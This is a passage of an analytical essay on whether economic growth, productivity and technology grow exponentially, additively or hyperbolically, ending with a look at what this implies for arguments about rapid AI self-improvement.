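Now suppose the government bans music. Performances fall to zero, which lowers GDP further. People have only food, just as they would if the quartet had never existed, but measured GDP is much lower than it would be in that case.

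The mechanism resembles Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol argued in the 1960s that activities whose productivity rises slowly, such as live music, become more expensive relative to everything else. If people still want them, these activities take up a growing share of spending and slow measured growth across the economy. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the quartet example to show that this effect can make GDP arbitrarily higher in the world where people are worse off.

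The 1% growth rate can reasonably be read as how fast people in the musical economy are getting what they want, since they now mostly want more music and music is growing slowly. Trammell himself tentatively grants that GDP growth might be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending reflects their attention. But this doesn't justify using the level of GDP to compare the two worlds, because GDP is still lower in the better one.

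Trammell uses a longer list of goods to explain why richer countries are almost always better places to live, even though GDP can be so misleading. Food output grows by 5% a year, quartets grow at half of food's rate, and haircuts at a third of it. Each new invention makes people better off and lowers long-run growth. But at any one time, every country can choose from the same list, so the countries with higher GDP have more of everything on it. Later decades also have more goods and higher GDP than earlier ones. GDP can therefore be a good guide to which of two countries is better off, or whether life has improved over a century, and still be a poor guide to which of two possible histories would have been better.

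### Products that become free

In Horii's model, productivity in making each good grows more slowly than exponentially. In Trammell's model, it grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite on a fixed date, after which people can have as much of the good as they like for free. GDP grows at a constant rate in both models.

Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they want, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

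Each good becomes free on its own date, and until then its price is proportional to the time left. Trammell's unit of time is arbitrary, so let it be 200 years. At any moment, people buy only goods that will become free within the next 200 years, because goods further off are too expensive to be worth buying. The table follows four of these goods.

| Years until free | Satisfaction, as share of maximum | Weight in spending (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity per year | Weight × growth |
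|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 10% | 0.38 | 5.3% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 1.39 | 1.4% | 2% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.92 | 2.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.18 | 10.9% | 2% |

As the free date approaches, the quantity of a good grows faster and faster, without limit. But people already have nearly all the satisfaction they can get from it, so their spending on it shrinks, which exactly offsets the faster growth. Every good contributes 2%, so the weighted average is 2% a year. Each good moves down the table and another takes its place, so growth stays at 2% forever.

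The exact cancellation depends on the formulas Trammell chose, but more generally, when people can have nearly enough of a good, fast growth in that good eventually adds little to GDP growth. His "tentative guess" is that something like this helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been nearly constant since new kinds of goods replaced population growth as its main source.

GDP can therefore follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart whether production of each good grows sub-exponentially, as in Horii's model, or hyperbolically, as in Trammell's.

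### Whether the growth is an illusion

In one case Horii describes, exponential economic growth would be almost entirely an artefact of how statisticians calculate it. Suppose people value goods only for being new, as with some kinds of fashion. Their satisfaction then stays constant while GDP grows forever. Measured growth speeds up if people tire of things sooner, because they spend more on new goods, whose productivity is improving fastest. Horii notes that advertising that draws people towards newer products therefore raises GDP growth, even if the attraction is illusory.

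In other cases GDP understates the improvement. Economists can express a gain in welfare in money by asking how much a person in an earlier year would have needed to spend, on that year's goods at that year's prices, to be as well off as someone is now. Horii responds to the charge that growth is illusory by arguing that welfare measured this way can grow exponentially or faster.

With the numbers from Horii's example, real GDP grows by 2% a year and is 7.4 times as high after 100 years. To live as well as people do then, a person at the start would have needed more than 16 times as much money. After 150 years, GDP is 20 times as high, and the person would have needed more than 256 times as much money. The amount needed becomes infinite before 200 years have passed. Welfare measured in money grows hyperbolically, with a returns exponent of 1.25, even though the productivity of every good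 grows sub-exponentially and satisfaction in the model's own units rises only linearly.

The amount becomes infinite because a person can get only limited satisfaction from any one good, and money can't buy goods that don't exist yet. Horii asks whether the reader would live 200 years ago in exchange for an arbitrarily large budget. For anyone who would refuse, the gain in welfare since then is infinite. Trammell and Jones give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836.

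However, this result depends on whether the new goods were for sale earlier, at any price. In Trammell's model, every future good is already on sale at a high price. The model's equations give two different answers, depending on whose prices we use.

| After | Real GDP has multiplied by | Money needed at the start to live as well as later | Money a later person has, relative to what they need to live as well as at the start |
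|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2.7 | 2.25 times | 4 times |
| 100 years | 7.4 | 4 times | infinite |
| 200 years | 55 | 9 times | infinite |

At the original prices, the gain grows only like t², which is sub-exponential. At later prices it becomes infinite after a century, because by then the free goods alone satisfy people as much as everything they originally had. Real GDP lies between the two. The choice of prices matters for real products too. johnswentworth (2024) observes in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* that electronics that would have cost millions of dollars in 1984 are now commonplace. At 1984 prices, many people with ordinary incomes own millions of dollars' worth of electronics, but few would say they live like millionaires.

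In some models, chain-weighted growth does track changes in welfare, even when households differ from one another. But these models have one consumption good and one investment good, so people can't shift their spending from old consumption goods to new ones, and that shift is what makes chaining misleading in Trammell's examples. The models show that chaining doesn't always mislead, but they don't show that it works well over centuries of new products.

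Trammell and Jones try to avoid the problem by estimating welfare in the United States without real GDP. They start from how much money people will give up to reduce their risk of dying, which researchers can infer from the extra pay that dangerous jobs offer. People give up more when their lives are better, but also when they are richer, because each dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to correct for this second effect. In their preliminary results, an American's expected lifetime satisfaction has risen five- or sevenfold since 1940, depending on the data. A conventional calculation, which assumes that consumption grew by 2% a year and that the satisfaction it can bring has a fixed upper limit, gives only about a twofold rise.

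If these estimates are roughly right, the gains from growth since 1940 are real and larger than the conventional calculation suggests. But an error of one percentage point in the interest rate would change the total by a factor of about 2.3. In the version that gives a sevenfold rise, all of the rise comes before 1980, and lifetime satisfaction falls by 0.5% a year after that.

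## What the record of economic growth looks like

Horii and Trammell explain how GDP could grow at a steady rate even if no single product grew exponentially. In practice, growth has been steadier in some countries, periods and measures than in others. American income per person has grown almost exponentially since the late nineteenth century. American productivity since the Second World War looks closer to a straight line, and the world economy's growth rate seems to have risen over thousands of years.

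### A forecast from 1929

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), the economist Charles Jones imagined a forecaster in 1929 who fits an exponential to American GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5% too high, even though the Great Depression, a world war and a long boom came in between. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

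A forecaster who expected American income to keep rising by the same number of dollars each year as it had from 1880 to 1929 would have ended up nearly 40% too low. An exponential therefore describes income over that century much better than a straight line.

The accuracy was partly luck, because growth fluctuated too much from year to year for Jones to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so the underlying rate could have doubled or fallen almost to zero. A later paper, *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002), puts growth at 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970, and calls the constant trend "only an approximation".

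Growth in other rich countries has been less steady. Six of the fourteen that Jones examined grew significantly faster after 1950 than before 1929, and all six except Australia had suffered badly in the Second World War. Growth then slowed significantly in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Jones suggests that these countries were rebuilding, which raises growth for only a few decades.

US real GDP grew by about 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with about 1.8% a year from 2000 to 2013. This is also evidence against Modis's S-curve, which implied that growth would slow progressively from 2013.

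### Productivity that rises in equal steps

Economists who doubt the exponential have mostly studied total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not accounted for by measured labour and capital. They usually start from the formula

GDP = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is hours worked, and α is capital's share of income, often about 0.3. TFP is A, the number that makes the two sides equal. It reflects technology, but also education, management and every error in measuring the rest.

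Standard theory assumes that total factor productivity (TFP) grows exponentially, so its expected increase next year is proportional to its current level. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that the expected increase is the same at every level, which would make the returns exponent 0 instead of 1.

In his simplest test, which resembles the forecast from 1929, Philippon fits both rules to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, where they do about equally well, and extends them to 2019. If TFP in 1947 is 1, a rise of 0.0245 a year takes it to 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019, close to what happened. An exponential through the same values for 1947 and 1983 would reach about 3.5 in 2019. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed after the early 1970s. Philippon thinks the slowdown needs no explanation, because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage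 of a larger total.

He also made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, re-estimating the trend each year from the data available by then. The additive rule did better in every country, and the exponential rule's typical errors were 30% to 60% larger. Some of these countries are weak evidence for additive growth, though. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 along a nearly straight line, but a poor country that adopts existing technology should see its growth rate fall as it catches up, whatever happens to productivity in the leading economies.

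When TFP grows linearly, income grows faster than linearly, because people also build more machines and buildings for each worker as they become more productive. If capital grows in step with output, the formula above makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or A^1.43 when α is 0.3. The table applies this to Philippon's American figures.

| Year | TFP | TFP growth per year | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour | Growth of output per hour |
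|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 0.035 | 3.5% |
| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.3% | 2.5 | 0.046 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 4.3 | 0.054 | 1.3% |

Output per hour rises by more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the long run it grows like t^1.43, which corresponds to a returns exponent of 0.3. Growth in GDP per person has slowed less, partly because a growing share of Americans had jobs for much of the period.

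Long-term forecasts depend on whether growth is assumed to be exponential or additive. With a constant population, Philippon's exponential forecast is that American GDP will double between 2020 and 2060, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. His additive forecast is that GDP will reach 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76.

### The Bayesian version

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test the two rules more formally. They start by giving the exponential rule a 90% chance of being right. They let the trend drift in both models, forecast ten years ahead using American data from 1890 to 2022, and shift the odds towards whichever model gave the actual outcome a higher probability. They count only a quarter of each shift in the log odds, because ordinary Bayesian updating tends to become overconfident when neither model is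 exactly true.

The odds between the additive and exponential models hardly change until the 1960s. Growth was slow before the First World War, and slow exponential growth looks much like a straight line. TFP began to rise faster in the 1930s, which made the record look more curved. By the 1980s the additive model has nearly all the weight, which it keeps except for a short dip in the 2000s. Its typical ten-year error is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP rises from 1 in 1890 to about 8 today.

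The same test suggests that Robert Solow, who founded modern growth theory in the 1950s, was reasonable to assume exponential growth. His data covered 1909 to 1949, and those years alone barely change the odds for or against it. Solow also remarked that the yearly growth rate looked roughly constant apart from a break around 1930.

Professional forecasters seem to have stopped assuming exponential growth in practice. Callum Jones and colleagues converted ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters into forecasts of total factor productivity, and found them much closer to the additive model than to the exponential one. When the survey forecasts and the additive model differed, the model was usually more accurate.

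Outside the United States, the additive model had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. Ireland is the exception in the text, but Greece is in the results table. The evidence for China was ambiguous. In the July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues state the claim more cautiously, calling American TFP growth "conditionally additive" and the other countries' figures consistent with the additive model but not with the exponential one.

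### Six years that change the answer

In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, Lange, Pütz and Kopp examined how GDP per person grew in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. They assumed that the yearly increase itself grows at a constant rate, and searched for the best-fitting rate between 0% and 6%, where 0% means linear growth.

The best rate was exactly zero in 11 of the 18 countries, including the United States. That is a stronger result than Philippon's, since linear TFP would still make income per person curve upwards. But it depends heavily on data from the financial crisis and its aftermath. When Lange and colleagues ended the data in 2007, only four countries had a best rate of zero. The best rate rose from zero to 0.7% for the United States, from zero to 2.8% for Finland, and from 0.25% to 3.2% for Britain. When they used data from 1970 to 2013 instead of 1960 to 2013, to leave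 out part of Europe's post-war recovery, the best rate was zero for 13 countries.

A deep recession near the end of a record pulls the whole fitted curve down, so whether growth from 1960 to 2013 looks exponential or linear depends on whether one treats the recession as a rare accident or as part of the trend. Lange and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on exponential growth but don't clearly establish linear growth.

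### How much depends on the noise

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges Philippon's paper on similar grounds. It calculates that the American TFP figures since 1954 are about 50 times more probable under the linear rule than under the exponential rule, which would be strong evidence.

Most of that factor, though, comes from how the two models treat random fluctuations. In the linear model, a typical shock is a fixed amount, so it shrinks as a percentage of TFP when TFP rises. In the exponential model, a typical shock stays the same percentage. American growth became steadier after the 1950s, which favors the linear model even though it has nothing to do with the shape of the trend. If shocks can shrink over time in both models, the factor falls from 50 to 1.56. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would then give the linear one a probability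 of only 61%.

Post-war data are unlikely to settle whether TFP grows exponentially or linearly. Suppose TFP starts out growing at 2% a year, and shocks of about 1.5% a year, the post-war American figure, permanently raise or lower its level. Even if we knew the initial growth rate exactly, the exponential and linear paths would take about 37 years to differ by two standard deviations. Callum Jones and colleagues give a figure of about ten years, but they assume smaller errors that don't accumulate.

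For the longer record, the LessWrong post uses British income per person since the thirteenth century, converted into a rough measure of TFP as in Philippon's paper, which fitted straight lines with breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Because any curve looks straight in short enough pieces, the author gives the exponential model the same three breaks. The data are then 3,742 times more probable under the exponential model than under the linear one. The author distrusts such a large number and suspects that the program may have missed the best fit or contained a mistake. The result is at most a sign that linear growth has no clear advantage over exponential growth in data spanning several centuries.

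The 2026 paper answers part of this criticism. Callum Jones and colleagues let the size of the shocks differ between four periods in both models, and the additive model still gets nearly all the weight. Their comparison of typical errors, 0.26 against 0.40, does not depend on the predicted size of the shocks. So the exponential model's forecasts have been too high since the war, and the fall in the percentage growth rate of American productivity is hard to dispute.

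An exact straight line is much less certain. Both papers compare a returns exponent of 0 with an exponent of 1 but don't test values in between. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reject models that curve upwards more gently than an exponential. Philippon makes a similar point about GDP per person. A quadratic curve fits the American figures since 1890 slightly better than an exponential, which is off by about $8,000 per person at the end of the period, but he thinks this shows only that the curve bends upwards.

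### Straight lines that add up to an exponential

Philippon's account depends heavily on the breaks. With American TFP in 1890 set to 1, it rose by 0.017 a year until 1933 and by 0.057 a year after that. He links the change to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which took decades to spread through factories and homes. The break around 1830 fits the usual dates of industrialization. The one around 1650 is harder to explain and may partly reflect people working more hours.

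He suggests a model in which a break has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring each year. After a break, the new yearly increase in TFP is a fraction of TFP's level at the time. He estimates this fraction at 0.35% in 1650, 0.82% in 1830 and 3.26% around 1930.

Over many breaks, growth in this model is no longer linear. If the breaks keep coming at the same average rate and the fractions don't tend to rise or fall, each era multiplies TFP by the same factor on average, so TFP grows exponentially, though in straight segments rather than a smooth curve. The fractions have actually risen from one break to the next, so the long-run record curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, although three breaks are too few to establish a trend.

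This also explains how the forecast from 1929 could succeed if TFP is additive. When TFP grows in equal steps, its percentage growth slows, so a forecast that extends the 1929 trend far enough will be too high. But the steps became larger after 1933, which would have put TFP above that trend for decades. Between 1929 and 1987, the larger steps roughly made up for the slowdown.

### Thousands of years of acceleration

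Over longer periods, the best-known equation describes population. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, derived a growth law for people who can cooperate, in which a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate:

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population from the start of the first century to 1958 and found that k was about 1. That makes the returns exponent about 2, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. In the fitted equation, population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

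In 1994, about halfway to that date, the world's population was slightly larger than the equation predicted. But the percentage growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2%, and it has since fallen below 1%. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, while the equation gives roughly two trillion for one month before the supposed doomsday.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that more people means faster technological progress, because each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Until the last two centuries, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. Suppose output on a fixed amount of land is A × √N, where A is technology and N is population. Output per person is then A/√N. If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence, N is proportional to A².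 If the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to N, the percentage growth rate of population is too, which gives von Foerster's equation.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others. As predicted, Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, the Americas ahead of Australia, and Australia ahead of Tasmania. But with so few regions, differences in climate, crops and animals could have produced the same order.

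In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead described world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes with fairly quick transitions between them. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. On this reading, growth within each era has a returns exponent of 1, and nearly all the acceleration happens when one era replaces another. Philippon's account also has breaks between periods, but growth within each period is linear rather than exponential.

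*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) returned to smooth acceleration but added chance. In its model, growth depends on the size of the world economy and on random shocks, each of which affects everything after it, so the model produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. The version posted in May 2026 (Roodman 2026) estimates the model from output since at least 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite in nearly every simulated future, with a median date of 2047.

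Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only a fifth of them should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness. The estimates seem to be smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because historians fill gaps in the record with smooth curves.

In a July 2020 draft, Roodman took the good fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, not that growth is bound to keep rising, and he doesn't expect infinite output. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objected that explaining the acceleration doesn't require elaborate statistics, because simple equations already lead to infinity if innovation drives growth and a larger population innovates more.

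The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to support smooth acceleration, and that a few separate jumps could also explain the record. A rough calculation supports his doubts about the data. If world population rose from 250 million in the year 1 to 450 million in 1500, von Foerster's equation implies that its growth rate rose by 80%. But even the average growth rate over that period is uncertain by a factor of eight, so nobody could detect an 80% change.

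The evidence that growth accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern of acceleration. Even on the lowest estimate of its size in the year 1, the world's population grew by only 0.065% a year up to 1500, and output per person hardly changed. World output grew by about 3% a year in the twentieth century, at least forty times as fast, so no single exponential can fit both periods.

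### Why theory seldom gives an exact exponential

Most growth theories produce exponential growth, but largely because economists build it in. In Solow's model, long-run growth in income per person equals the rate of technological progress, which Solow took as given. Lange and colleagues reviewed the main schools of growth theory and found that most of them also build in exponential growth, by holding constant a ratio such as the share of income that people save, which leads to constant percentage growth.

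Economists later built models to explain the growth rate. In one family of models, output is proportional to a broad kind of capital that includes skills, so saving a fixed share of output makes capital grow exponentially. This exponential growth requires the exponent on capital to be exactly 1. Charles Jones points out that output per unit of capital must also stay constant. If technology raised that ratio exponentially, the growth rate itself would grow exponentially.

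Another family puts research at the centre, and its main equation looks like this:

dA/dt = c × R × A^φ

A is technology, R is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, while a negative φ means that new ones get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

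| φ | Technology if R is constant | Technology if R grows at n% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | exponential, at n% a year |
| 0.5 | grows like t² | exponential, at 2n% a year |
| 1 | exponential | double exponential |
| above 1 | infinite at a finite date | infinite at an earlier date |

The early research models assumed φ was exactly 1, the knife-edge value. The steady growth rates Jones documented are strong evidence against them. The number of American scientists and engineers in research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. If φ were 1, growth should have risen about fivefold too, from around 2% a year to around 10%.

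Jones instead lets φ take any value below 1 and has the number of researchers grow at rate n, so long-run growth is n/(1−φ). This removes the need for an exact value of φ, but steady exponential growth now requires the number of researchers to grow at a constant percentage rate. A country can manage that for a long time by moving more of its workers into research, but not forever if its population stops growing. Once the number of researchers levels off, technology grows only as a power of time.

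Philippon uses a thought experiment to argue against φ = 1. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, American GDP today would be about twice as large under an exponential model, or more than $20 trillion higher, which he finds wildly implausible. Under the additive model, it would be only about 15% higher. But the early start would also fade in importance in Jones's alternative, where long-run growth is still exponential, so the thought experiment is evidence against φ = 1 and not against exponential growth in general.

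Additive growth has a similar problem. If φ is 0, the yearly increase in TFP should be proportional to the number of researchers, so five times as many researchers should have produced yearly increases five times as large. Philippon acknowledges this and suggests strongly diminishing returns to research as one possible explanation. Callum Jones and colleagues infer from constant yearly increases that φ is close to 0, but that follows only if effective research effort has also been constant. Constant yearly increases and constant percentage growth both seem to require rising effort and growing difficulty to offset each other in a particular way.

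Accelerating growth does not require such a coincidence. With Kremer's square-root formula and a population that always expands to the limit of its food supply, R is proportional to A², so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+2). Technology then becomes infinite at a finite date for any φ above −1, which is why Roodman finds accelerating growth easier to explain than constant growth. This feedback between technology and population weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer produced extra people.

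American growth since the nineteenth century may therefore have been steady because rising research effort happened to offset falling returns, without any returns exponent equal to 1. Horii's theory offers another way to get steady growth without that exact value. Either explanation would undermine GDP as an example of a naturally exponential process, even if everyone agreed on how to define GDP.

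The objection in premise 2 is therefore the wrong one. A sceptic can accept the published figures and still deny that GDP follows an exponential law. But the figures don't support a general tendency for growth to slow down, because the largest departure from an exponential in the long record is the acceleration between the ancient world and the twentieth century.

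## Whether rarity in nature counts against rapid AI self-improvement

Most of the measured outbreaks and solid tumours grew more slowly than an exponential from early on, and any exponential growth soon ended. A sceptic who wants to apply this to AI still needs a reason to expect AI research to behave the same way. One possible reason is statistical. If lasting exponential growth is rare, a new claim of it is probably wrong. Another is that everything that grows has a ceiling. A third is that whatever slows growth elsewhere, such as crowding or exhausted supplies, has a counterpart in AI research.

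### What to compare AI with

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives a careful version of the statistical argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability. He thinks only strong evidence could make it credible, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

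How low the starting probability should be depends on what we compare AI with. Lasting exponential growth looks very unlikely judging by measured outbreaks and tumours, but fairly common among technologies. The history of the world economy can support almost any answer, depending on how one counts.

Hanson's three eras contain two accelerations in growth, the start of farming and the start of industry. Two accelerations in roughly two million years is a chance of 0.01% per century. But output doubled only about 26 times in that period (eight times in the hunting era, eleven in the farming era and seven since about 1820), so the chance is about 8% per doubling. At 3% growth a year, the world economy doubles about four times a century, which makes the chance of another acceleration nearly 30% per century. If it shortened the doubling time by as much as the earlier two did, output would then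 double every three weeks to three months. Two events are far too few to support any of these numbers, but they are the only past accelerations of this kind.

The burden of proof also depends on the size of the claim. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take 20 years. He concludes that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, which is why most advocates assume hyperbolic growth. But if intelligence doubled every four months, the same increase would take only three years and four months. He also sets aside weaker economic claims about AI, which he thinks merit serious consideration. Ten years of AI progress in one year would be dramatic, but claiming it would require much less evidence than claiming the intelligence explosion he argues against.

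Felten also approaches the subject through growth rates. His first Princeton CITP post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, treats the Singularity as a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow. In the next post, he considers anything faster than exponential growth ruled out, because nothing becomes literally infinite. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. A double exponential, for example, stays finite at every date, and Ord calls such growth a neglected possibility.

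### Technologies that kept improving

Technologies are probably the closest comparison to AI self-improvement, because people improve them on purpose and often use one version to help design the next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It compares formulas by how well they forecast the later part of each record from the earlier part.

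One forecasting rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time. (Moore's original law was that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Another was Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two sets of forecasts were nearly the same because production usually grew exponentially as well.

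Exponential improvement for a decade or more is common among technologies with good records. These records probably overstate how common it is among all technologies, since long price series exist mostly for products that succeeded. If Wright's law is the cause, exponential improvement requires exponentially growing production. At a factory that makes the same quantity every year, where costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, costs fall by 20% between the tenth and twentieth years, but the next 20% cut takes until the fortieth.

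Moore's law in its original sense has lasted longest. According to Thorstad, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is almost exactly 25 doublings in 50 years.

Kurzweil generalized from such records to a "law of accelerating returns", which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes as an exponential trend in technological progress that he thinks makes the Singularity inevitable. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Modis replies that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves.

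Both examples have an obvious limit, though. There are only about 80 stable elements, and Italy has a finite area. Kurzweil hasn't shown that a successor will always appear, and Modis hasn't shown that a series without such a limit must level off within any particular time.

### How early a ceiling shows

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, initially grows at 10% a year and follows a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 1,000. It stays within 10% of a plain exponential until it has grown about 100-fold, which takes 47 years. By then its growth rate has fallen only from 10% a year to 9%.

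| Ceiling | Value in year 35 | Growth rate in year 35 | Growth by the time it is 10% below the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.1 | 7.5% | 11-fold, in year 25 |
| 1,000 | 32.1 | 9.7% | 101-fold, in year 47 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.1 | 10.0% | 100,000-fold, in year 116 |

In year 35, the quantities with ceilings of a thousand and a million differ by 3%, although one will end up a thousand times larger than the other. Few real records are accurate enough to show a 3% difference.

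Some S-curves show signs of their ceiling earlier. In a Gompertz curve, which fitted the mouse tumours, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting size, the rate has halved by the time the quantity has grown 32-fold. How much we can learn about a ceiling from early data therefore depends on what causes the slowdown, and a sceptic who knows only that some ceiling exists doesn't know the cause.

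It is hard to predict when an epidemic will stop growing, even though the cause of its growth is well understood. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) added confinement to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In the model, a lockdown stops the epidemic only if its strictness passes a threshold. While cases were still rising, even a visible slowdown in new infections wasn't enough to predict when they would peak, or to tell whether the lockdown had passed that threshold. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths diverged very quickly.

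Better data would not have solved this. Castro and colleagues found the same uncertainty in artificial data without errors, because many combinations of infection and confinement rates fit the rising part of the curve and then lead to very different outcomes. They recommend giving probabilities for different outcomes instead of a date. Maier and Brockmann came within 7% of the final case counts in China, but they used data from weeks when growth had already slowed to a power law.

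Modis's own forecasts fit this pattern fairly well. From data up to 1988, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and the figures for the following decade matched his projection. AIDS already caused about 1% of deaths in 1988, so the curve was almost halfway to the ceiling. His other ceilings have been less accurate. He thought internet use had peaked at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% of people in the European Union, but it now exceeds 90% in both.

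In 2012 he argued that the transistor count would rise by a factor of at most eight. His latest data point was an Intel processor with about 3 billion transistors, which would put the limit at about 25 billion. The 2022 figure of 114 billion is for an Apple processor that joins two chips, but even one of them has 57 billion. Doubling 3 billion every two years would have given 96 billion by 2022.

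In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the inference that growth with a limit must be safe as "bounded, therefore harmless". He observes that a supernova's heat is finite but still deadly to anyone nearby. Nuclear chain reactions are a less extreme example of growth that is bounded and brief but still enormous.

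Modis also argues, without relying on curves, that society restrains runaway trends, often without anyone planning it. Road deaths in the United States rose until the 1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for about six decades, although the number of cars kept growing. People may well restrain AI too. But road deaths took more than twenty years to level off, even though people could count them throughout. Restraint that slow would come too late for a process that finished in two or three years.

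### Physical limits are mostly far away

Physics does limit growth. In his 2011 essay *Galactic-Scale Energy*, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. After about 400 years, waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water, whatever the source of the energy. After 1,350 years, people would need the entire output of the Sun, and after 2,450 years, that of every star in the galaxy.

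Economic growth could outlast growth in energy use if people got more value from each unit of energy. Holden Karnofsky considered this possibility in *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as large as today's.

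Karnofsky does not take this as a reason to expect an uneventful century. He argues that present growth is too fast by historical standards to be normal, and that it could accelerate explosively as well as stagnate or collapse.

These limits are far beyond the growth in dispute. A thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings. The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of the world's data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. That could grow 400-fold before it matched all the energy that people use now, and it would have to grow another 10,000-fold to reach Murphy's boiling point. Power stations and money would run short long before then, but those are practical limits that can't be derived from the laws of physics.

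Even Modis leaves room for much more computing power. He expects it to fall short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10^50 operations per second by a factor of at least 10^25, mainly because nobody will want so much. An upper limit of 10^25 operations per second is still millions of times what the fastest supercomputers can do.

Some physical limits are much closer. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. If they shrank to the width of one atom, a flat chip could hold a hundred times as many, which is less than seven doublings. This is a better argument for sceptics than any about the galaxy, because AI developers use chips. But the limit on transistor size doesn't limit how many chips they buy or how well their software uses them.

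### Chollet and Yudkowsky on bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for machine learning, argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, tools and a culture as well as a brain. Improving the brain alone, he says, soon stops helping, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output if its other machines are slow. Yudkowsky's reply quotes the essay at length.

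He adds that self-improving systems are everywhere. Better manufacturing robots help make better robots, and larger empires can raise larger armies. He argues that none of these has grown explosively because other parts of the system become bottlenecks and opposing forces appear. Science is the closest case to a self-improving AI, and he regards its progress as linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period.

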